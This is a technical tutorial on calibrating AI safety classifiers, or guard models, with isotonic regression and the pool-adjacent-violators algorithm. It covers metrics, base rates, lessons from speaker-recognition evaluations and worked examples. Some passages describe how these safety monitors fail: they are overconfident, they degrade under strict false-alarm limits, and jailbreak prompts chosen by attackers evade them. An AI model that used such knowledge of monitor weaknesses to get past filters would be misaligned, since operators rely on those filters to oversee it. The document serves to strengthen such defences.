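# Calibrating AI safety classifiers with isotonic regression (the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm)

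## Why classifier scores need calibrating, and what speaker recognition learned about it

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a response or a whole conversation for harm or misuse. Chatbot operators run one on users' messages, the chatbot's answers, or both. Many are fine-tuned language models, known as guard models. If a guard model's scores were accurate probabilities, about 90% of the prompts it scored near 0.9 would be harmful. Suppose an operator has people label a thousand such prompts and finds that 700 are harmful. The model then overstates the risk at that score, and about three in ten of the prompts blocked by a rule at that score will be harmless.

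Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, or the process of producing that agreement. The process requires a calibration set (labelled items not used to train the classifier) and a method for fitting a map from scores to probabilities. Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing map, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV) computes it. PAV assumes only that the true chance of harm never falls as the score rises (the monotonicity assumption). Much of the theory behind using PAV for calibration comes from speaker recognition, where researchers needed reliable probabilities for events as rare as one in a thousand.

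### What a filter does with a score

Safety classifiers are a widespread safeguard in chat applications, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems. A filter compares the classifier's score with thresholds to choose an action. It commonly passes everything below a lower threshold, blocks everything above a higher one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. A harmful item that gets through is a miss, and a harmless item that the filter flags is a false alarm. Raising a threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more misses.

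A guard model's score usually comes from its choice of a single word. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute the score by rescaling the model's raw output values for the two verdict words, $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$, into two probabilities that sum to one.

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

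The result lies between 0 and 1, but rescaling doesn't make it match how often such prompts turn out to be harmful. Some providers don't present their scores as probabilities. Amazon's Bedrock service returns one of six values for its content filters, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and AWS's *Score definitions* describes the value as the strength of the match to a safety check's definition.

An operator can run a filter without knowing what its scores mean. To compare guard models, *Iris Content Guard* (2026) sets each model's threshold at the lowest score that flags no more than 5% of safe items. This rule uses only the order of the scores. It doesn't show how many of the flagged items are harmful, which depends on the base rate, the share of harmful items in the traffic. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones. On a benchmark where half the prompts are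 harmful, about 95% of the prompts it flags are harmful. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, then 100,000 prompts contain 100 harmful ones, and the filter catches 90 of them along with 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. To choose between blocking a prompt automatically and sending it to a human reviewer, an operator needs to know how likely a prompt with that score is to be harmful in the filter's actual traffic.

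### Discrimination and calibration

A classifier can discriminate well, meaning that it ranks harmful items above harmless ones, without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. A classifier that gives 0.6 to every harmful prompt and 0.4 to every harmless one ranks them perfectly, but its probabilities are poor because all the prompts at 0.6 are harmful and none at 0.4 are. A classifier that gives 0.1 to all 1,000 prompts is perfectly calibrated, since one in ten is harmful, but it is useless as a filter because it gives harmful and harmless prompts the same score.

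Proper scoring rules put numbers on the quality of stated probabilities. Such a rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster states the true probability. The two best known are the Brier score and the log loss. With $p_i$ for the stated probability of harm and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

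The Brier score is proper because its expected penalty is lowest when the stated chance of harm $p$ equals the true chance $q$. The expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, and its slope in $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the minimum is at $p=q$. The absolute error $|p-y|$ is not proper. For an item with a true chance of 0.7, its expected value is lowest at a stated probability of 1, so it rewards overconfidence.

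Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly evaluated guard models on how well they classify, with little attention to calibration. Studies that do measure calibration commonly report the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, then averages the gaps between each bin's average stated probability and its observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of items. In the guard literature, the stated probability is usually the model's confidence in its own verdict, and the observed frequency is how often that verdict is right. The results for the two imaginary classifiers are as follows.

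| Classifier | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for harmful, 0.4 for harmless | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 for every prompt | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0 |

The useless classifier scores better on all three measures because they use the probabilities as given. A calibration map that sends 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0 brings the perfect ranker to zero on every measure. No map can make a classifier useful if it gives every input the same score, so bad probabilities are easier to fix than bad ranking.

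Real guard models often have that fault. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared thirteen of them on public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard 8B was best at ranking, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94.06 out of 100, but its ECE was 13.84%. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, scored slightly lower on ranking, at 92.66, but had the lowest ECE in the comparison, 8.75%. ECE alone can miss important differences between models. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, 12.63% and 12.74%, but their log losses are 0.50 and 1.69. Log loss grows without limit as a model's confidence in a wrong answer approaches certainty, so it picks up confident mistakes that ECE can hide by averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

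A model can also have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than another and still miss more harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, at 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Gemma-2-9B missed 7.5%, with a worse ECE of 0.168.

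When guard models are miscalibrated, they are mostly overconfident. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on twelve datasets and found that most predictions from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for classifying prompts and 11.4% for classifying responses. Lek and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to training only on a single verdict word, which lets a model rely on alarming phrases. That is plausible, but their experiment, which scores the same weights in two ways, compares ranking and classification accuracy, so it does not isolate the effect on calibration.

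### Log-odds, and why the base rate matters so much

Calibration is easier to reason about on the log-odds scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has about 2.2, and 0.999 has about 6.9. For a guard model with two verdict words, the log-odds are $z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}}$.

The log-likelihood ratio of a score $s$ is the log of how much likelier that score is among harmful items than among harmless ones. Bayes' rule then becomes an addition:

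$$\ln\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid s)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid s)}=\ln\frac{P(s\mid\text{harmful})}{P(s\mid\text{harmless})}+\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. The first term on the right describes the classifier and does not depend on the base rate. The second describes the traffic. Suppose a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark that is half harmful. The base-rate term is zero there, so the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1. Move the same classifier to traffic with one harmful prompt in a thousand and the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. A number that was honest on the benchmark is wrong by a factor of a hundred in use, even if the classifier behaves exactly as before.

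The usual alternatives to PAV are two parametric methods, Platt scaling and temperature scaling, and both work on this scale. Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset, so that the log-odds of harm become $as+b$. Temperature scaling fits only a slope, by dividing the log-odds by a single number called the temperature.

Hu fitted a single temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the items and tested it on the other half, and ECE fell by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, the value for Llama-3.1-8B, a stated probability of 0.99 shrinks to about 0.62. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so if the threshold stays at 0.5, no verdict changes and Llama-3.1-8B still wrongly flags 85% of harmless items.

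### Speaker recognition and the change of 2010

Speaker recognition faced this problem earlier. The basic task is to decide whether the same person speaks in two recordings. Researchers call each pair of recordings a trial, a same-speaker pair a target and a different-speaker pair a non-target. The system gives each trial a score, which is higher when a match is more likely. Brümmer (2010), in *Measuring, refining and calibrating speaker and language information extracted from speech*, points out that the base rate of targets depends entirely on the use. At a door with a voice check, most people are who they say they are. In a database search or in monitoring, true matches may be very rare. A system that reports a well-calibrated log-likelihood ratio can serve both, because each user combines the ratio with the base rate that applies.

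The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran regular public evaluations of these systems. Until 2010 entrants had to submit a yes-or-no decision for every trial as well as a score, and NIST charged them for their mistakes at a fixed cost per miss and per false alarm, under an assumed base rate. That base rate was synthetic. It modelled an application and did not have to match the share of true matches in the test data. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, show that the three settings collapse into one number, the effective prior:

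$$\tilde\pi=\frac{\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}}{\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}+(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{fa}}}$$

For instance, a base rate of 1% with misses weighted ten times as heavily as false alarms gives an effective prior of 0.092, which NIST used in its evaluations from 1997 to 2008. In 2010 NIST changed it to 0.001. This raised the likelihood ratio above which a well-calibrated system should accept a pair from about 10 to 999.

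After the shift, entrants were at first "at a loss as to how to calibrate their systems", Brümmer and de Villiers write, and NIST underestimated how many trials it needed for a reliable test. Both problems arose because, at an effective prior of 0.001, the false-alarm rate weighs 999 times as much as the miss rate. Accepting just one non-target pair in a thousand is about as bad as rejecting every pair. The threshold therefore has to sit among the highest non-target scores, where an ordinary calibration set contains almost no examples to help place it. Brümmer and de Villiers plot two 2010 systems whose calibration was fitted on data from the 2008 evaluation; one was well calibrated on the new data and the other was badly calibrated.

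Researchers addressed this by using more data. Any two recordings of different people make a non-target trial, so the number of possible non-target trials grows with the square of the number of speakers, and they could create these trials in bulk. By the 2012 evaluation, NIST was asking for likelihood ratios instead of yes-or-no decisions. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) describes calibrating one entry from that year on about 120 million scores.

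Brümmer credits the change to George Doddington, one of the organisers, and calls it a "crazy idea" that showed the systems could do more than their builders had believed. The systems could rank well at the extreme setting, but many teams lacked a reliable way to set the threshold.

### What carries over to safety filters

Harmful requests are rare in most live traffic, and a filter that annoys one harmless user in a hundred may be unacceptable. Safety classifiers therefore operate in conditions close to the 2010 setting, and they too tend to perform poorly there. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that a model reads. Several detectors separated attacks from benign prompts reasonably well overall but did badly under a strict limit on false alarms. The paper attributes this largely to calibration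 but acknowledges that it ran no dedicated calibration study.

A strictly increasing calibration map preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot change how many attacks a detector catches at a given false-alarm limit. If a detector fails even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, the fault is in its ranking near the top of the scale. For example, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that reasons before its verdict. It had 99.8% of its scores pinned at 0 or 1 and kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-alarm limit of 1%. Calibration cannot separate items that share the same score. The paper's label-only guard had smoothly spread scores, and scaling them with a single temperature cut its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

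Safety classifiers also differ from speaker recognition in places, most seriously in that they face adversaries. Nobody is trying to fool the system in a manufactured non-target pair, whereas attackers search for prompts that a guard model scores as safe. For those prompts, the relation between score and harm may differ from the one in the calibration set. On a set of jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard still classified well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%, compared with an average of 14.4% on the ordinary prompt benchmarks.

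Speaker recognition had little trouble with labels, because the researchers who made the recordings knew whether two of them came from the same person. Prompts are harder to label, because whether one is harmful depends on a written policy and on someone's reading of it. The seven benchmarks that Hu combined define unsafe content differently. For one of them, ToxiGen, Hu dropped the items that human raters had placed in the middle of the toxicity scale, although live traffic includes such items. An operator also cannot create new labelled prompts by pairing up old ones, so the 2010 remedy takes much more work here.

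Policies also change, and the meaning of a calibrated probability changes with them. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. *Iris Content Guard* computes two scores from it, a strict one that counts controversial content as harmful and a loose one that does not. The same prompt can correctly have a high probability of harm under one policy and a low one under the other. A calibration map therefore applies to the policy used to label its data, and a new policy requires new labels.

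### PAV as calibrator and as yardstick

Speaker recognition researchers use PAV both to calibrate scores and to measure how well a system is calibrated. To calibrate, they fit a map on a calibration set, and the operator applies it to new items. To measure calibration, they run PAV on the labelled test data, which gives the best probabilities that any non-decreasing map could have assigned to those items. The gap between that ideal and the system's actual result is the loss due to poor calibration, separate from any weakness in ranking.

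Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV Algorithm Optimizes Binary Proper Scoring Rules*, prove the result that justifies using PAV as the yardstick. On a given labelled set, the PAV solution is the best non-decreasing assignment of probabilities to scores under every regular proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, the log loss and the weighted error of yes-or-no decisions at any fixed threshold. It can therefore be computed without first deciding how to weigh misses against false alarms. They prove the same for log-likelihood ratios, whatever the base rate.

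Despite that theorem, Brümmer and du Preez chose strictly increasing parametric maps to calibrate their own speaker recognition systems. They kept PAV in what they call a "supporting role", as the reference for judging how well the parametric maps had done, and they consider its optimality particularly important for this role. They do not explain why they chose parametric maps. They do discuss two objections to PAV as a calibrator, and regard both as answerable. The first is that PAV assigns no value to scores absent from the calibration set, which they answer with interpolation. The second is that its flat stretches give different scores the same probability, which they answer by adding an arbitrarily small upward slope.

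Results from the same field suggest that the parametric maps add little loss. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer calibrated a system with a fitted slope and offset and tested it on 25 sets of trials, using a log loss that weights targets and non-targets equally. The loss averaged 0.376, compared with a floor of 0.370 obtained by fitting PAV with the test labels. However, this measure averages over a wide range of operating points, so a small gap does not guarantee good performance at an effective prior of 0.001.

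The proof applies only to items in the labelled calibration set, but a calibrator also has to assign probabilities to prompts outside that set, including some that score higher than anything in it.

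## How the PAV algorithm works, step by step

PAV takes a list of labelled scores and returns a probability for each one. Sort the $n$ items of the calibration set by score, lowest first, and let $y_i$ be 1 if item $i$ is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Isotonic regression looks for the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_n\le 1.$$

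Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the Brier score. Without the order condition, the sum would be smallest at $p_i=y_i$, which copies the labels and doesn't help with the next prompt. The order condition is the monotonicity assumption written as a constraint. As Brümmer and du Preez point out, PAV uses only the order of the scores, so it gives the calibration items the same probabilities whether an operator supplies a guard model's probabilities or its log-odds.

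### Pooling twelve prompts

The algorithm starts with each item in its own block and uses the item's label as the block's probability. It then finds two neighbouring blocks where the left one has a higher probability than the right one, pools them into one block, and sets that block's probability to the share of its items that are harmful. It repeats this until no neighbouring blocks are out of order.

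Suppose twelve prompts, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1. PAV works from left to right and finds the first violation between prompts 3 and 4, where the label drops from 1 to 0.

| Pooling | Left block | Right block | New block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prompt 3, at 1 | prompt 4, at 0 | prompts 3–4, at 1/2 |
| 2 | prompts 3–4, at 1/2 | prompt 5, at 0 | prompts 3–5, at 1/3 |
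| 3 | prompt 6, at 1 | prompt 7, at 0 | prompts 6–7, at 1/2 |
| 4 | prompt 9, at 1 | prompt 10, at 0 | prompts 9–10, at 1/2 |
| 5 | prompt 8, at 1 | prompts 9–10, at 1/2 | prompts 8–10, at 2/3 |

The fifth pooling shows why the algorithm has to look back. Prompts 8 and 9 were in order until prompt 9 joined prompt 10 and its probability fell to 1/2, below that of prompt 8. After the fifth pooling the new block stands at 2/3, above the 1/2 of prompts 6–7, and nothing is out of order any more. Prompts 1 and 2 share the value 0, and prompts 11 and 12 share the value 1. Combining each pair into one block changes no probability, and *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) includes this tidying as the algorithm's last step. The result has five blocks:

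| Prompts | Labels | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 0 | 0 |
| 3–5 | 1 0 0 | 1/3 |
| 6–7 | 1 0 | 1/2 |
| 8–10 | 1 1 0 | 2/3 |
| 11–12 | 1 1 | 1 |

The Brier score of these probabilities on the twelve prompts is 0.153. Half the prompts are harmful, so a constant probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. Pooling violations in a different order, such as from the right or at random, would produce the same five blocks, because the problem has only one solution.

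Sorting is the slowest part. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) gives the running time as proportional to $n\log n$ with sorting, and to $n$ if the scores are already in order. Each pooling removes one block, so there are at most $n-1$ poolings. If the program stores each block's size and its count of harmful items, each pooling takes only two additions. The program must also avoid rescanning the whole list after every pooling. The version in *The Synergy Between PAV and AdaBoost* (Wilbur, Yeganova and Kim, 2005) goes back only to blocks next to a recent pooling and makes at most $2n$ comparisons.

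### Tied scores

Items with the same score need merging before the algorithm starts, because otherwise the result depends on the order in which they happen to appear in the file. Wilbur and colleagues replace each group of tied items with a single point whose value is the share of harmful items in the group and whose weight is the number of items.

Suppose prompts 5 and 6 in the example have the same score. If PAV treats them as separate points, it assigns 1/3 to prompt 5 and 1/2 to prompt 6, despite their identical scores. Merging them first gives a single point with value 1/2 and weight 2. PAV then pools that point with prompt 7, which has value 0, and the result is 1/3. This is below the 1/2 of prompts 3–4, so PAV pools prompts 3 to 7 into one block with value 2/5.

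Tied scores are common in safety classifiers. Amazon's Bedrock content filters, for example, return only six values, so PAV has at most six points to fit, however many items the operator labels. PAV then does little more than compute the share of harmful items at each value and pool adjacent values whose shares are out of order.

### A formula for a single probability

A closed formula gives the same answer without any pooling. Let $r_{i,j}$ be the share of harmful items among items $i$ to $j$. Then

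$$p_t=\max_{i\le t}\ \min_{j\ge t}\ r_{i,j}.$$

Each starting point $i$ at or below item $t$ has an endpoint $j$ at or above $t$ that makes the average from $i$ to $j$ as low as possible. The fitted value at $t$ is the highest of these lowest averages.

For prompt 9, the lowest average ends at prompt 10 whatever the starting point. Only the starting points remain to be compared:

| Start at prompt | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
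|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average up to prompt 10 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 2/5 |

The highest is 2/3, for the run from prompt 8 to prompt 10, the block that PAV found. The formula is useful for proofs and for checking a program's output, but computing every probability with it is much slower than pooling because it compares so many runs.

### Why pooling is right

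If all the items in a block must share one probability, their total squared error is lowest when that probability equals the fraction of the items that are harmful, for the same reason that the Brier score is proper. The error keeps rising as the probability moves away from that fraction in either direction.

When two neighbouring blocks are in the wrong order, the left block's share $a$ is greater than the right block's share $b$. The constraint requires a left value $u$ no higher than the right value $v$. If $u<v$, then either $u<a$ or $v>b$, since otherwise $a\le u<v\le b$, which contradicts $a>b$. Raising $u$ reduces the error if $u<a$, and lowering $v$ reduces it if $v>b$. The error is therefore lowest when the two values are equal, and the best common value is the share of harmful items in the two blocks combined.

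This argument treats each block as a unit, but a full proof must also show that splitting a block never helps. Wilbur and colleagues give the property that rules out a helpful split. In a pooled block, every run starting at the left end has an average at least as high as the whole block's, and every run ending at the right end has an average at least as low. In the block 1 1 0, the runs starting at the left end average 1, 1 and 2/3, and those ending at the right end average 0, 1/2 and 2/3. Splitting the block would therefore put the higher average on the left, which the constraint forbids. The run 0 1 lacks this property, and PAV leaves it as two blocks.

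When the algorithm stops, each block's values are the best non-decreasing fit to that block alone, and the values do not decrease from one block to the next. No other non-decreasing assignment can fit better overall, because it would have to fit at least one block better.

### One solution for every proper scoring rule

The argument relies on only two properties of the squared error: it is lowest when the stated probability equals the share of harmful items, and it doesn't fall as the stated probability moves away from that share. Other proper scoring rules have both properties, which is why the theorem of Brümmer and du Preez covers every regular proper scoring rule. A rule is regular if its penalty is finite, except perhaps when a forecaster states a probability of 0 for something that happens or 1 for something that doesn't.

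Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of penalties for yes-or-no decisions, taken over all thresholds. At a threshold $\eta$, a filter flags everything with a probability above $\eta$. The penalty is $1/\eta$ for a miss and $1/(1-\eta)$ for a false alarm, so a false alarm counts $\eta/(1-\eta)$ times as much as a miss. The weights $\rho(\eta)$ determine the scoring rule. Equal weights give the log loss, and weights of $6\eta(1-\eta)$ give three times the Brier score. Putting all the weight on one threshold gives the penalty for running a filter at that threshold.

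That last cost is a step function of the stated probability, with a jump at the threshold, so it is not convex. Brümmer and du Preez found that existing proofs for PAV relied on convexity, and they replaced that assumption with the weaker one that the cost never falls as the stated probability moves away from the observed share. Their extension matters in practice because an operator with a fixed threshold incurs this kind of cost.

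The five blocks from the example illustrate the theorem. The table sets the loss from a miss at 1 and compares the total loss from thresholding the PAV probabilities with that from the next best cutoff in the list of twelve.

| Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Prompts flagged | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Next best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 3–12 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
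| 1.5 | 0.6 | 8–12 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 11–12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

A proof in *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem* (Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel, 2019) shows why a single set of probabilities can serve all these operators. When false alarms matter more, flagging many prompts is less worthwhile, so the best cutoff can move up the list but not down. The flagged sets are therefore nested, as in the table, and one rising sequence of probabilities can produce all of them. If that sequence is best at every threshold, it is also best for any weighted average over thresholds. Jordan and colleagues describe Brümmer and du Preez's result as a rediscovery of one that Barlow and colleagues published in 1972.

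Parametric maps don't have this property. Jordan and colleagues note that the best parameters generally change with the loss function, sometimes substantially, so Platt scaling can give different probabilities when fitted to the log loss than when fitted to the Brier score. The property also generally fails if the probabilities are allowed to rise and then fall. An operator who suspects that content with the very highest scores is less harmful than content scored just below it therefore can't fit that shape and keep the guarantee.

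### The link with the ROC curve

The ROC curve plots a filter's detection rate (the share of harmful prompts it flags) against its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless prompts it flags) at every possible threshold. The example has six prompts of each kind. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged harmful prompt moves the curve up by 1/6, and each newly flagged harmless one moves it right by 1/6. The curve dips inward wherever harmless prompts outscore harmful ones. Its convex hull is the tightest outer boundary without dents, and it crosses each dip with a straight line.

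*PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007) showed that calibrating with PAV is equivalent to computing this hull. Each block corresponds to one straight segment of the hull. The segment's slope is the block's share of all harmful prompts divided by its share of all harmless ones, which is the block's likelihood ratio. The block's probability follows from that ratio by Bayes' rule, as *Beta calibration* explains. Because the example has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the slope equals the odds of harm.

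| Block | Harmful | Harmless | Slope | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts 11–12 | 2 | 0 | vertical | 1 |
| Prompts 8–10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Prompts 6–7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Prompts 3–5 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Prompts 1–2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) proves the equivalence through a simpler diagram. It takes the prompts from the lowest score up and plots the number of harmful prompts so far against the number of prompts so far. In the example, a string stretched tightly underneath the points touches them at (0, 0), (2, 0), (5, 1), (7, 2), (10, 4) and (12, 6). The slopes between these points are 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, which are the PAV probabilities. Rescaling the axes turns this diagram into the ROC curve and the string into its hull.

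The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. In the example, it rises from 0.78 for the raw scores to 0.85 for the PAV probabilities because PAV used the labels to find pairs in the wrong order and turned them into ties. The gain was measured on the same twelve prompts that PAV was fitted to, so it may not carry over to new ones and does not mean that PAV has improved the classifier.

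Lim and Won (2012), in *ROC Convex Hull and Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, show that the hull is the maximum likelihood estimate of the ROC curve if the true curve has no dents. This is the monotonicity assumption again, since a dent would mean that the chance of harm falls somewhere as the score rises. Small samples produce dips by chance, which the hull correctly smooths over, but PAV also hides any dips that are real.

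### Do flat blocks lose information?

PAV gives every score in a block the same probability, so the original scores cannot be recovered from its output. For example, the output no longer shows that the classifier ranked prompt 10 above prompt 8. Brümmer and du Preez argue that the relevant information is whether an item is harmful, and that proper scoring rules measure this information. These measures include expected log loss, which is the cross-entropy of information theory. A map that minimises them keeps as much of the relevant information as any non-decreasing map can.

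The reply holds for the fitted data. Prompts 8 to 10 form a block because their labels contradict their ranking, and no non-decreasing map could have used that ranking. The reply is weaker for new data, because the true chance of harm might rise from 0.6 to 0.75 across that range of scores, and three labels are too few to detect that rise. A flat block may mean that the scores in it carry equal risk, or only that the calibration set is too small to separate them.

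Flat blocks also limit where an operator can set a threshold. Suppose four prompts have the labels 1 0 1 0 in rising order of score. PAV puts them all at 1/2, so a rule based on the probability must flag all four or none. An operator who can tolerate only one false alarm must then flag none, but with the raw scores could flag the top two and catch one harmful prompt. It is therefore worth storing the raw score with the probability and using it to break ties, as *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) suggests for items in the calibration set.

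### From fitted items to new ones

Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955) used the method in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information* to estimate several probabilities whose order they knew in advance, from a number of trials at each. They pooled neighbouring ratios that were out of order and proved that the result is the maximum likelihood estimate, which also minimises the log loss. Their examples were biological assays, which measure how often subjects respond to a dose, and proximity fuzes, which set off a shell near its target. According to Jordan and colleagues, several other statisticians independently reached similar results in the same decade.

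*Transforming Classifier Scores Into Accurate Multiclass Probability Estimates* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2002) introduced isotonic regression as a way to calibrate classifier scores, an alternative to Platt scaling and to sorting scores into fixed bins. In an assay, estimates at the tested doses can be enough, but a classifier's operator already knows the labels of the calibration set and needs probabilities for unlabelled prompts.

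The optimality theorem does not cover prompts outside the calibration set. Suppose a classifier's scores are unrelated to harm, half of all prompts are harmful, and the calibration set has just two items. There is a one-in-four chance that the lower-scoring item is labeled 0 and the higher-scoring item 1. PAV then returns probabilities of 0 and 1, which have a penalty of zero under every proper scoring rule. On new prompts at those two scores, the expected Brier score is 0.5, twice the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. A low calibration error on the fitted items doesn't show that PAV will do well on new prompts either. Berta and colleagues show that this error is always exactly zero, because PAV sets each block's probability to the observed frequency in that block.

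For new prompts whose scores are not in the calibration set, the operator also has to choose an interpolation rule. Wilbur and colleagues use a simple one. A score between two known scores gets the average of their probabilities, and a score beyond either end gets the probability at that end. They suggest a straight line between neighbours where data are sparse, and add that no choice is optimal without further assumptions. Suppose prompt 7 scored 0.62 and prompt 8 scored 0.70, with probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3. A new prompt at 0.64 could then get any of three values:

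| Rule between known scores | Probability at 0.64 |
|---|---|
| Keep the value of the score below | 0.50 |
| Straight line | 0.54 |
| Average of the two neighbours | 0.58 |

The choice makes no difference inside a block, where both neighbours have the same probability. It matters most where neighbouring scores are far apart and the probability jumps sharply from one block to the next. Menon and colleagues say that straight lines break most ties among new items, but the lines slope only in the gaps between blocks, so two new prompts that fall inside the same block still tie.

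PAV should do well on new data when the calibration set is large. Menon and colleagues note that if the classifier ranks items by their true chance of harm, PAV's estimates converge on the true probabilities as the set grows, under mild conditions. The order constraint also limits overfitting. Berta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on two classes of a public dataset, Covertype, and calibrated it both with isotonic regression and with bins that had no order constraint. As the number of bins grew, the unconstrained method began to overfit the calibration set, and its log loss on test data rose. Isotonic regression stopped adding blocks at about the point where its test loss was lowest, and it reached a lower loss than the unconstrained method with fewer blocks. They had to smooth the block averages first, because a probability of exactly 0 or 1 can make the log loss infinite.

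One dataset is weak evidence, and other results are less favourable. In *Venn predictors and isotonic regression*, Vovk (2012) cites an earlier finding that Zadrozny and Elkan's procedure can be poorly calibrated on new data. He proposes a modified method, the Venn–Abers predictor, which is guaranteed to be well calibrated if the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Prompts labelled last year, or drawn from a public benchmark, may not be exchangeable with this week's traffic.

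## Choosing the score and collecting labelled examples

The scores in a calibration set limit how finely PAV can separate items, and the labels determine what the resulting probabilities mean.

PAV gives tied items the same probability, so a score with more distinct values lets it make finer distinctions, but these are useful only if the order of the values is related to harm. Adding a little random noise to every score would break all the ties, but the order among previously tied items would be meaningless, and with enough data PAV would pool most of them back together.

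### The log-odds of the verdict word

For a guard model that gives its verdict as a word, the natural score is the log-odds of "unsafe". Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and two prompts rarely share a value. PAV gives the same result for probabilities as for log-odds if neither is rounded. But computers and log files round numbers, and probabilities close to 1 lose the most information. The table shows four log-odds values as probabilities, rounded to two decimals and stored in two number formats (bfloat16 is a 16-bit format common in language models).

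| Log-odds | Probability | Two decimals | bfloat16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.9933 |
| 7 | 0.9991 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.9991 |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.999994 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

In bfloat16, the probability of "unsafe" rounds to exactly 1 when the log-odds are above about 6.2. PAV must then give all those prompts the same calibrated probability, even if harm is much more common at log-odds of 12 than at 7. An operator should therefore store the log-odds. Storing the unrounded probability of "safe" also works, because bfloat16 keeps very small numbers distinct. The classifier's raw outputs need enough precision too, since bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 come in steps of 1/8.

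### Classification heads and probes

A classification head is a small trained layer that turns a model's internal representation of a text into a score. ResponseGuard, the single-pass guard from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, has a head whose log-odds lie between −10 and 10, so its probabilities lie between about 0.00005 and 0.99995. A 32-bit number can represent these without rounding them to 0 or 1. ResponseGuard's ECE was low, and its intermediate scores were informative. Its error rate was 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% when the least confident half were excluded.

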